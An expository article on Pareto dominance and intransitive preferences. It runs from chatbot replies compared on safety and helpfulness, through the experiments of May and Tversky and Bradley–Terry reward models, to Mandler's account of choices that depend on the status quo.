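# Pareto dominance and intransitive preferences when several objectives are combined

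## What Pareto dominance decides and what it leaves open

Pareto dominance is a rule for comparing options in more than one respect. One option Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and strictly better in at least one. The rule is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists mostly use it to compare how well off each person is under different options, so a reform that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off dominates leaving things as they are. Engineers apply the rule to designs, such as cars compared on speed and safety. Database researchers apply it to query results, and machine learning researchers apply it to the behaviour of trained systems, such as chatbots compared on helpfulness and safety.

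Few people object to Pareto dominance, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Someone who has to choose anyway must make a further judgement, such as how much helpfulness to give up for a little more safety. If that judgement changes from one pair to the next, the resulting preferences can form a cycle.

### Scores, dominance and the front

An *objective*, or criterion, is a respect in which options get a score. With d objectives, an option x has a *score vector* s(x) = (s₁(x), …, s_d(x)), where higher numbers are better. Option x *dominates* y if sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) for every i and sᵢ(x) > sᵢ(y) for at least one i. Two options are *incomparable* if each is better than the other on some objective, so neither dominates. The *Pareto front* of a set consists of the options that no other option in the set dominates.

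Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about combining two painkillers. Here are three possible replies, with their scores for (safety, helpfulness):

- A = (5, 1), a refusal that sends the user to a pharmacist
- B = (4, 2), general advice without doses
- C = (3, 3), a full answer with doses

A is the safest and least helpful of the three replies, C is the most helpful and least safe, and B is between them on both. No reply dominates another, so all three lie on the front. This is usually the case in reinforcement learning (training by trial and numerical reward) when there are several rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single best behaviour typically does not exist in this setting, so the goal becomes to recover the whole front.

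A preference is *transitive* if preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z. Dominance is transitive whenever every option has a score on every objective. Suppose x dominates y and y dominates z. Then sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) ≥ sᵢ(z) on every objective i, so x is nowhere worse than z. On some objective j, x also scores strictly higher than y, so sⱼ(x) > sⱼ(y) ≥ sⱼ(z). Hence x dominates z. Dominance therefore cannot form a *cycle*, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, because x would then dominate itself.

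### When comparisons on a single criterion are missing

The proof needs every objective to rank all the options, because the ranking guarantees that if x is no worse than y, and y is no worse than z, then x is no worse than z. When people compare options two at a time, their judgments do not always form such a ranking.

Asudeh, Zhang and colleagues (2014) encountered the problem in *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons* while looking for a cheap way to find the front from crowd workers' answers. Their options have no scores. Workers answer questions such as which of two films has the better story, and an answer stands only if enough of them agree (60% in the paper's case studies). Otherwise the pair is undecided on that criterion. One option dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and the other is better on none, so an undecided pair counts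 as "no worse".

Now take three options and three criteria, and let each criterion decide exactly one pair:

- criterion 1 puts x over y
- criterion 2 puts y over z
- criterion 3 puts z over x

Every other comparison is undecided. Each criterion is consistent on its own, because it decides only one pair. But x dominates y, y dominates z and z dominates x, so the front is empty. This could not happen if each criterion gave the objects scores. If "undecided" meant "equal score", criterion 1 would give y the same score as z and z the same score as x, so x could not score above y.

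The standard algorithms for finding a front drop an option from all further comparisons as soon as another option dominates it. This is safe when dominance is transitive, because the second option also dominates everything that the dropped option dominates. Without transitivity, the dropped option may have been the only one that dominated some third option, so Asudeh and colleagues had to keep comparing dominated options with the rest.

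Their circle of dominance is a constructed example, and they report none in the real comparisons they collected. In one study, students judged ten US cities by weather, living expenses and job opportunities. In the other, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged ten photographs by colour, sharpness and landscape. Their data did contain contradictory loops within single criteria, amounting to 2.9% and 2.2% of the question outcomes in the two studies. Those loops come from noisy answers to one question and would become less common with more workers per pair, whereas the constructed circle occurs even without noise.

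A similar cycle arises in population ethics, with people in place of criteria. Larry Temkin described it in 1987 using three states: in u, persons 1 and 2 exist with welfare 2 and 1; in v, persons 1 and 3 exist with welfare 1 and 2; and in w, persons 2 and 3 exist with welfare 2 and 1. Each pair of states has one person in common, and if absent people count as "not opposed", u beats v, v beats w and w beats u. Each of these comparisons rests on a single person, but Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that cycles remain possible even under a rule that ranks one state above another only when all but one of the individuals strictly prefer it and the last does not prefer the other.

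The rest of the argument assumes that every option has a score on every objective. Dominance is then transitive, so any cycle must come from something other than dominance.

### How few pairs dominance ranks

Draw two options at random, and suppose the d objectives are statistically independent and continuous, so that exact ties have probability zero. On each objective the first option is the better one with probability 1/2. It is better on all d with probability 2^(−d), and the other option is better on all d with the same probability. Dominance therefore ranks the pair with probability

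2 × 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d).

If each objective is equally likely to favor either of two options, independently of the other objectives, the probability that one option Pareto-dominates the other is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/4 for three, and 1/512 for ten. Adding objectives to judge more carefully therefore tends to leave fewer pairs of options that Pareto dominance can rank.

Real objectives are rarely independent. Dominance ranks more pairs than the formula gives if the objectives tend to rise together, and fewer if they trade off against each other. A, B and C are an extreme case of a trade-off because each reply's two scores add up to 6. A reply that is safer than another is therefore less helpful by the same amount, so dominance ranks none of the three pairs.

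The Pareto front grows accordingly. For ten options and three independent objectives, its expected size is about five. In the data of Asudeh and colleagues, 3 of the 10 photographs and 4 of the 10 cities were undominated, so a person who wanted one city still had to pick among four. These fronts are somewhat smaller than five, as one would expect, because the definition used counts undecided comparisons as "no worse" and so makes it easier for one option to dominate another.

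### Incomparable is not the same as equal

Unranked pairs are not ties, because a slight improvement to one option would break a tie but can leave an unranked pair unranked. In the example, let A+ = (5, 1.5) be the refusal with one useful sentence added. A+ dominates A because it is just as safe and more helpful. C is incomparable to both A and A+, since it is less safe and more helpful than either. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", C would be as good as A and as good as A+, so A and A+ would be equally good, which contradicts A+ dominating A.

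The economist Amartya Sen nevertheless studied the rule that declares ties, now called the *Pareto extension rule*, in 1969 and 1970. Under this rule, x is at least as good as y unless y dominates x. *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2006) discusses it alongside an alternative that John Weymark worked out in 1984. Both belong to the theory of social choice, where individual people's rankings serve as the objectives, and both respond to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining such rankings has all the properties one would like. Sen required the combined ranking to compare every pair and gave up part of transitivity, while Weymark kept transitivity in full, allowed some pairs to go unranked, and arrived at the plain Pareto rule.

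Sen gave up the transitivity of ties. Strict preference under his rule is just dominance, so it remains transitive (*quasi-transitivity*) and never cycles, and some option is always unbeaten. But A ties with C, C ties with A+, and A+ beats A. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, point out that the rule therefore fails Suzumura consistency, which forbids any loop of "at least as good as" steps that contains a strict preference. This matters because anyone with such a loop is exposed to a money pump. Somebody who holds A+ and is willing to swap at a tie can exchange it for C, exchange C for A, and then pay a little to get A+ back.

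Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that a relation can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all its strict preferences and ties exactly when it meets this condition. Dominance meets it if pairs in which neither option dominates are left unranked. If those pairs are treated as ties, dominance no longer meets the condition and can't be extended to such a ranking.

One can also leave the gaps in place and describe the preference by several functions at once, with x preferred to y only when all the functions agree. The pair (safety, helpfulness) is already such a description. Economists have asked the converse question of whether, given an incomplete preference and no objectives, one can find functions that produce it. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gives conditions under which a vector of utility functions represents a preference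 that is not too incomplete. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extend the idea to lotteries. They show that the standard axioms of expected utility, without the one that requires every pair to be comparable, yield a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

Evren (2012) notes that the set of functions representing a preference over lotteries typically includes some that do not respect strict preferences, so one of these functions may rate two lotteries as equal even though the preference strictly ranks them. Drago and colleagues observe that finding the smallest number of functions that reproduces a given finite partial order is also computationally hard in general (NP-hard). It can therefore be difficult to tell how many objectives lie behind an incomplete preference.

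### A cycle that never breaks dominance

Leaving the gaps open is no help to somebody who must choose between A and C. What happens when they are filled?

Dominance does not force preferences to be cyclic. Suppose a function f turns each score vector into one number and increases strictly in every objective. If x dominates y, then f(x) > f(y), so ranking by f agrees with dominance wherever dominance ranks two options. The ranking is also transitive, because the order of the real numbers is. Turning several scores into one number like this is called *scalarisation*. The most common choice of f is a weighted sum, which certain axioms require but dominance alone does not. With a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on helpfulness, A scores 3.4, B 3.2 and C 3.0. Swapping the weights reverses the order. For preferences without scores, Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that every transitive but incomplete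 ranking has a complete and transitive extension.

It does not prevent them either. Consider this rule for choosing between two replies:

- If their safety scores differ by more than 1 point, the safer reply wins.
- Otherwise the more helpful reply wins, and if they are equally helpful, the safer one.

The rule is not a silly one. If safety scores are only accurate to about a point, it makes sense to ignore small differences and to act on large ones. It is also the kind of threshold with which the psychologist Amos Tversky drew circular choices from experimental subjects in 1969. Applied to the three replies it gives:

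| Pair | Safety gap | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | helpfulness | B |
| B and C | 1 | helpfulness | C |
| A and C | 2 | safety | A |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

The threshold rule never violates dominance. Suppose x dominates y. If x is safer by more than a point, x wins on safety. Otherwise, x wins because it is more helpful or, if the two are equally helpful, because it is safer. Dominance therefore does not rank any of the pairs in the cycle. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, identifies several criteria and imperfect discrimination between cases as two conditions that produce intransitive preferences in fields from law to biology, and the threshold rule combines them.

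A slightly stronger condition than respecting dominance pair by pair might seem to rule out the cycle. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) gives a natural candidate. It describes a chooser by two relations: a *sure* ranking for the easy comparisons, which is transitive but may be incomplete, and the chooser's *actual picks* from every pair, which may cycle. The picks must follow the sure ranking wherever it applies. A sure comparison also must not overturn a pick: if the chooser picks x over y, and y is surely better than z, the chooser must pick x over z. The same holds if x is surely better than y and the chooser picks y over z.

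Nishimura and Ok's extra condition rules out some cycles that dominance alone allows. Suppose A+ dominates A, and somebody picks A over C because A is safer, and C over A+ because C is more helpful. Both picks respect dominance, but they form a cycle of A+ over A, A over C and C over A+. The condition forbids this cycle because whoever picks A over C must also pick A+ over C. The same reasoning excludes any cycle of three in which one option dominates another.

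The threshold rule passes the test, though. The winning reply still wins if it gets better, or the losing reply gets worse, on either objective. So the rule counts as a preference structure in the sense of Nishimura and Ok, even though it cycles through A, B and C, where every pair is incomparable.

Pairwise comparisons give little help in choosing among all three replies at once. Nishimura and Ok propose choosing from the *top cycle*, the smallest group of undominated options in which each option beats every undominated option outside the group. Here the top cycle contains all three replies. Klimenko suggests ranking options by their average result against the whole set, but each reply wins once and loses once, so all three tie.

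The cycle has a second description that does not mention thresholds. Say that a *context* is whatever decides, apart from the two replies' own scores, how the objectives are weighed in a given comparison (the size of the gap counts as context here, since it belongs to the pair and to neither reply alone). Let there be two contexts:

- *Safety first*: compare on safety, and use helpfulness only to break ties. The ranking is A, B, C.
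- *Helpfulness first*: compare on helpfulness, and use safety only to break ties. The ranking is C, B, A.

Each ranking is transitive and respects dominance, but together they produce a cycle because {A, B} and {B, C} fall under "helpfulness first" while {A, C} falls under "safety first". There are eight ways to assign the two contexts to the three pairs. Six produce an ordinary ranking, and the two that produce a cycle are those where {A, C} gets one context and both neighbouring pairs get the other. A gap threshold produces this pattern because A and C are further apart than A and B or B and C.

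Nishimura and Ok prove a similar result in general. For every preference structure, there is a set of transitive, possibly incomplete rankings such that the sure ranking is what all of them agree on, and a pick is whatever at least one of them supports. So a coherent ranking supports each pick a cyclic chooser makes, though not the same ranking each time. A cycle is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, since a person may have a good reason for every comparison in it.

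### One score per reply

Developers of language models commonly collect pairwise comparisons of replies and fit a *reward model* to them, a learned function r that gives each reply one number. The usual link between the numbers and the comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers x to y to the logistic function of the difference in scores:

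P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and the probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when r(x) > r(y). To reproduce the cycle, the scores would have to satisfy r(B) > r(A), r(C) > r(B) and r(A) > r(C), which no three numbers can satisfy. The same limit applies to any model, logistic or not, that assigns one fixed number to each reply and predicts that the reply with the higher number is preferred, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. The argument does not cover a model that processes both replies together, or one that receives the context as an input.

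A Bradley–Terry model can still be fitted to these preferences, but the order of its scores depends on how often raters see each pair, even when their judgements stay the same. If raters follow the threshold rule without error and see each of the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The model then predicts a 50% chance of either outcome in each comparison, although the outcomes are certain. If raters see {A, C} twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, B second and C last. It predicts that A beats B about 60% of the time, although B always beats A in the data. If they instead see {A, B} and {B, C} more often than {A, C}, C ranks first.

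A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its actions or responses. A chatbot's policy gives each possible reply a probability. Dominance compares policies by their average scores, so a policy that chooses between A and C by coin toss averages (4, 2), the same as always giving B. Training against a reward model shifts the policy towards replies with high r. With {A, C} overrepresented in the data, the chatbot would learn to refuse the painkiller question, although every rater who compared the refusal with general advice preferred the advice.

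## Students choosing partners and gambles: the experiments of May and Tversky

The cycle among the three painkiller replies came from an invented rule, but economists and psychologists have been testing since the 1950s whether people's actual choices form cycles. Much of the debate goes back to two sets of experiments on students, one about marriage partners and the other mostly about gambles.

### Better on two criteria out of three

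A majority of voters can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even though each voter ranks the three consistently. The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that the same thing could happen inside one person, with criteria in place of voters. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes how he tested the idea on 62 college students, who had to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners:

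| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | highest | lowest | middle |
| y | middle | highest | lowest |
| z | lowest | middle | highest |

May showed the students one pair of partners at a time, on separate occasions, and did not let them answer that they had no preference. Seventeen of the 62, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

All 17 of May's students whose choices were circular went in the same direction. Coin tossing would produce about as many circular choices, but in both directions. Three choices between two options have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so 25% of students who tossed a coin for each pair would be expected to choose in a circle, with about eight students going in each direction.

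May's explanation was that these students picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria:

- x beats y on intelligence and wealth
- y beats z on intelligence and looks
- z beats x on looks and wealth

No partner dominates another here. The rule also never picks a dominated option over the one that dominates it, because an option that is worse on no criterion can't lose the count. May (1954) concluded in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences, even approximately, in many economic situations.

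If each of three criteria ranks the three options at random, independently of the others, the probability that the rule produces a cycle is 1 in 18. Each criterion has 6 possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. For the rule to give x over y, y over z and z over x, each of these three steps needs at least two votes, so at least six votes in all. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the steps, since agreeing with all three would make it circular. Every criterion must therefore agree with exactly two steps, and only the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy do. Each of these disagrees with a different step, and no step can have two votes against it, so the three criteria must use each ranking once. There are 3! = 6 ways to do that. The opposite cycle adds another 6, for a total of 12 out of 216.

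May designed his table to be one of those 12 combinations. His result suggests that some people follow the rule, but it doesn't show how often they meet options on which the rule cycles. If the criteria tend to agree, such options will usually be rarer than 1 in 18.

May also asked about each pair only once, so a student's circle could have been a mistake. Moscati describes a check that the sociologist Arnold Rose published in 1957. Rose had 74 students compare the seriousness of 13 crimes, two at a time, and repeated the exercise two months later. The students produced 341 circles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the original circles did not recur. The circles that did recur involved crimes that the students had ranked as very close, and Rose attributed most of the circles to carelessness. But his students were judging on a single criterion, so they had less reason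 than May's to produce circles.

### Gambles a small step apart

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles that do come back. He built five gambles, each of which pays a sum of money with some probability and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
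| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Students saw the payoff as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some students to ignore these small differences and choose the larger payoff, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were as far apart as a and e.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the 8 who chose the gamble with the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

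The students did not always give the same answer to the same pair, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if a student chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, the student also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students broke this condition, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

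The spacing of the gambles matters. Tversky gave 36 other students the same gambles and two variants. Thirteen students met his selection criterion on the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he reduced the payoffs and the steps between them.

In Tversky's second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He kept 15 students, estimated how large a gap in intellectual ability each one needed before choosing on that basis, and built a new set of five applicants to suit that threshold. The students then judged every pair three times, and 30.7% of the triples of applicants were circular. The best-fitting model with weak stochastic transitivity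 predicted 19.9%, and a threshold rule predicted 30.2%.

None of the 15 had noticed that they had chosen in circles. A few flatly denied that they could have done so and asked to see the record. One student first attributed his cycles to a mistake, but when Tversky explained the threshold rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky called a threshold rule like the one that ranked the painkiller replies in a cycle a *lexicographic semiorder*. In his example, an employer hires the candidate with the higher IQ score if the two scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced candidate.

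### When adding up differences is transitive

A chooser with a threshold throws away some of what he knows about each pair, but cycles do not depend on that. In Tversky's more general *additive-difference model*, every difference counts. A person finds x at least as good as y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ(x) is the person's own score for x on criterion i, and φᵢ is an increasing function that turns a difference in scores into an advantage. It satisfies φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), so whatever speaks for x speaks equally against y. If every φᵢ is linear, meaning φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive tᵢ, the model reduces to a weighted sum and is transitive. Tversky proved exactly when transitivity holds:

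- With one criterion, always.
- With two criteria, if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t, so that the two functions are the same apart from the unit of measurement.
- With three or more criteria, if and only if every φᵢ is linear.

The condition for two criteria is enough because it reduces the model to a weighted sum. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two differences, the model ranks x at least as high as y when φ₂(tδ₁) ≥ −φ₂(δ₂) = φ₂(−δ₂). Because φ₂ is increasing, this is equivalent to tδ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.

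May's partners show how preferences can cycle with three criteria. Suppose the highest partner on each criterion scores 3, the middle one 2 and the lowest 1, and the same φ applies to all three criteria. Then x leads y by 1 point on intelligence and 1 on wealth but trails by 2 on looks, so the total is 2φ(1) − φ(2). The comparisons of y with z and of z with x give the same total. If φ is linear, the total is zero and all three partners tie. If φ(2) is less than 2φ(1), so that a lead of 2 counts for less than two leads of 1, the result is May's cycle. If φ(2) is more than 2φ(1), the cycle reverses. The best-two-of-three rule is the extreme case in which a lead of 2 counts for no more than a lead of 1.

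The ratio φ(δ)/δ is the weight given to each point of difference. This weight is constant only if φ is linear; otherwise it depends on the size of the gap. For both the marriage partners and the gambles, the gap is therefore the context that determines how the criteria are weighed.

Tversky thought that how information is presented would affect which method people use. Voters who hear the candidates one at a time will tend to score each candidate as a whole, which gives a transitive ranking. They are more likely to add up the differences between them on each issue if the campaign goes through the issues one at a time.

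### Cycles or changes of mind

Someone whose preferences vary from day to day can look circular without ever being so. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to choose from. She takes whichever is nearer to the room where she teaches that day, so her rankings are:

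- Monday: alumni centre, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni centre, library

In the long run she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although she follows a consistent ranking every day. Her three rankings form the same pattern as May's table, with days in place of criteria.

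Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. Let P(x, y) be the share of times the person picks x over y. Every such mixture satisfies the *triangle inequality*:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2.

The same reasoning applies as in the count for May's rule. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so an average of rankings cannot exceed two either. The converse also holds for up to five options. If every cycle of three satisfies the inequality, some mixture of rankings fits the choices. The adviser's choices add up to exactly 2, the most the inequality allows.

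Six of Tversky's eight students exceed the limit somewhere, but only one does so by a statistically significant margin. The result for the student who chose gamble e over gamble a 85% of the time is not significant (p = 0.34). The evidence had already weakened on Tversky's own criterion, weak stochastic transitivity. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had used the wrong distribution for his significance test, and with the right one only one violation remains significant.

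Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two further sets. One student violated the inequalities significantly, on two of the three sets. Across 54 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would give two or three such results. The test seems reasonably sensitive. When they simulated choices from 1,000 randomly drawn violations of the inequalities, it detected 77% of them, though mild cycles would be harder to detect.

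However, people with transitive preferences can violate the triangle inequality, and people with intransitive preferences can satisfy it. Suppose somebody always ranks x over y over z but chooses wrongly 5% of the time on the pairs {x, y} and {y, z} and 25% of the time on {x, z}. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which violates the inequality. Somebody who alternates between a cycle and its reverse would pick each option in a pair half the time and easily satisfy it.

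In 2008 Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt proposed that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks intransitive models describe "more than five percent of the population". Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, took this up with 11 sets of three lotteries and 100 students at the University of Warwick. The set that worked best was:

- £15 with probability 2/3, otherwise £3
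- £10 for certain
- £27 with probability 1/3, otherwise £5

They took the idea from a paradox that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described in 1959. The £15 lottery pays more than the sure £10 two times in three, the sure £10 pays more than the £27 lottery two times in three, and the £27 lottery pays more than the £15 lottery five times in nine. Anybody who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose intransitively among the three.

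On this set, 59% of the students made circular choices the first time and 60% did when they answered the same questions again, and 26% made the same cycle both times. On the other ten sets, 4% to 35% of students made cycles in each round, and 1% to 17% repeated the same one. In the set with the most circular choices, the most common cycle ran in the opposite direction to the paradox: students chose the sure £10 over the £15 lottery, the £27 lottery over the sure £10, and the £15 lottery over the £27 lottery. So the paradox helped to find the lotteries but does not explain most of the circular choices in that set.

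Butler and Pogrebna calculate that someone like the adviser, with a new ranking drawn for every choice, completes a given cycle at most 8/27 of the time. Adding 1/27 for the reverse cycle makes one third, which is far too low for shifting preferences alone to account for the 59%. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), Birnbaum nevertheless argued in 2020 and 2023 that shifting preferences combined with random errors could explain the choices. His "true and error" model assumes that a person keeps one preference for a whole session, may have a different one in the next, and makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the pair. Repeating a pair within a session helps to measure the errors, because someone whose preference has not changed can only contradict himself by mistake.

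### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues bring in another clue, the time each choice takes. People choose faster and make fewer mistakes when they have a strong preference, so mistakes should tend to be slow. Take all the choices a person makes between x and y, and let Q(x, y, t) be the share of them in which the person picks x and takes no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person really prefers x, or is at worst indifferent, if

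Q(x, y, t) ≥ Q(y, x, t), whatever the value of t.

Whatever the time limit, the person picks x within it at least as often as y. This holds for noise of any shape, as long as the noise averages zero and stronger preferences lead to quicker choices.

The adviser's choices illustrate how this condition separates a mixture of rankings from a true cycle. She picks the alumni centre over the library on Mondays and Fridays, when the two are next to each other in her ranking. She picks the library on Wednesdays, when it comes first and the alumni centre last. If she decides faster when the gap is wide, her quickest choices favour the library, even though she picks the alumni centre more often overall. The condition then fails, and we can't conclude from her choices that she prefers the alumni centre. A person with a true cycle can satisfy the condition on all three pairs.

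They applied the method to two earlier experiments with simple gambles, one with 60 participants and one with 30. It settled 57% of the preferences in the larger experiment and 77% in the smaller. For each participant, they then took the possible cycles in which the method settled every comparison and calculated the share that were intransitive. This share averaged 19% in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller. A typical participant with a cycle gave up a little money for slightly better odds several times in a row, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger payoff. Tversky's students did the reverse. It was as if these participants ignored small differences in money rather than in probability.

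The theorem is about a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but experimenters see only a limited number of repetitions. One cycle that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present as genuine includes a preference the participant expressed in 60% of about 20 choices. A fair coin would land heads at least that often a quarter of the time, so some of these cycles could be due to chance.

After accounting for noise, the share of people who cycle depends on how cycling is defined. If cycling means choosing in a way that no mixture of consistent rankings can explain, the best estimate from unscreened students is 1 in 18, about what false alarms would produce. If one cycle supported by response times is enough, the share is at least half of the participants in the smaller experiment and nearly all in the larger one. The 26% who repeated their cycle in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment fall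 between these estimates, but that figure comes from a single set of lotteries designed to provoke cycles, and repetition is its only correction for noise.

### Learning a majority vote from comparisons

May's rule can also serve as a statistical model. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, replace the single score of the Bradley–Terry model with three hidden attributes per option, which they estimate from records of which option beat which. An option wins a comparison if, after some random noise, it is ahead on at least two of the three attributes. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that x is ahead of y on each attribute, x wins with probability

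p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

With logistic noise, each p is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one attribute. If May's partners again have attribute values of 1, 2 and 3, each partner beats the next one in the cycle 58% of the time. Multiplying all the values by three raises this to 91%. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the model can produce cycles of any length in which every win is as close to certain as one likes.

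However, the model is harder to fit. Fitting means searching for the attribute values that make the observed results most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is a concave function of the scores. It has no lesser peaks, so a program that keeps increasing it will reach the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model of this kind cannot have a concave log-likelihood if it can produce cycles.

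Let f(x, y) be the probability that an option with attributes x beats one with attributes y, and suppose that log f is concave, so that its value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. Suppose also that there is a cycle, in which f(x, y), f(y, z) and f(z, x) are all greater than 1/2. Each option appears once in first place and once in second, so the average of the three pairs is (m, m), where m = (x + y + z)/3. Concavity then makes f(m, m) greater than 1/2. But f(m, m) is the probability that an option beats an exact copy of itself, which has to be 1/2, so the cycle is impossible.

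The log-likelihood of the majority-vote model is therefore not concave, so a search for its maximum may stop at a peak that is not the highest. This caused little trouble in practice. Makhijani and Ugander ran each search five times and got almost equally good fits every time.

They compared the model with two others that can produce cycles, using data from seven elections, a collection of 100 rated jokes and matches between 35 video-game characters. The three models did about equally well on the elections, but on the jokes the majority-vote model had about a third less prediction error than the other two. Cycles were uncommon in all the data, making up 476 of the 6,545 triples of game characters (7%) and only 90 of the 161,700 triples of jokes. The joke data began as rankings by individual users, so the cycles come from pooling people who are each consistent. The model's three attributes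 for the jokes may therefore represent groups of users with different tastes rather than three criteria that any one person uses.

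## Keeping what one has: choice that depends on the status quo or the menu

In Tversky's experiments, the criterion people used depended on the size of the gap between two options. It can also depend on what a person already has. People tend to stay with the status quo, so two people with the same tastes may each refuse to swap with the other. The economist Michael Mandler argues that this is a reasonable way to handle incomparable options, and that the resulting intransitive choices need not be harmful.

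Suppose a company is choosing its chatbot's answer to the painkiller question, and it replaces its current answer only with one that dominates it. The options, scored for safety and helpfulness as before, are the refusal A = (5, 1), the refusal with a useful sentence added, A+ = (5, 1.5), and the full answer C = (3, 3).

| Current answer | Proposed answer | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | keeps A |
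| C | A+ | keeps C |
| A | A+ | switches to A+ |

An observer who sees only the outcomes would record that the company chose A over C, C over A+, and A+ over A, which is a cycle. In both choices involving C, the company kept its current answer, which was A in the first and C in the second. An observer who didn't know this might think that improving the refusal made the company prefer the full answer to it.

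### Judgements and choices

"Preference" can mean a judgement about which option is better for oneself (*psychological* preference) or the choice a person makes (*revealed* preference). Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, uses this distinction to question the two axioms that economists usually require of a rational chooser, completeness and transitivity. A person's judgements may well be transitive without covering every pair of options. Because people always end up with something, their choices do cover every pair, but those choices need not be transitive.

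In the example, the company's judgements consist of one comparison, A+ over A, which can't form a cycle on its own. Its choices cover all three pairs and form a cycle. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, claims that people can always violate the axioms in one of these two ways without making decisions that leave them worse off, by keeping what they have until somebody offers them something unambiguously better.

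This would also explain the *endowment effect*, where people often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose somebody is sure only that a mug is worth between $5 and $10 to her. If she trades only when she is sure of not losing, she will pay up to $5 for the mug and won't sell it for less than $10. Behavioural economists usually assume instead that owning the mug changes her preferences. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats the owner and the non-owner as two different people, so nobody can tell whether a trade makes her better off.

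*Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, generalizes the idea. It divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of *implementation*, which covers how to act when preferences leave a choice open. In one of its experiments, 470 students answered questions about a picture of a mug. Students who imagined owning the mug would sell it for anything above $11.23 on average, while students who imagined buying it would pay up to $7.02. Two other groups imagined owning neither the mug nor the money and having to choose between them. One group named the smallest sum they would choose over the mug, $9.50 on average, and the other named the largest sum they would pass up to get it, $7.36 on average.

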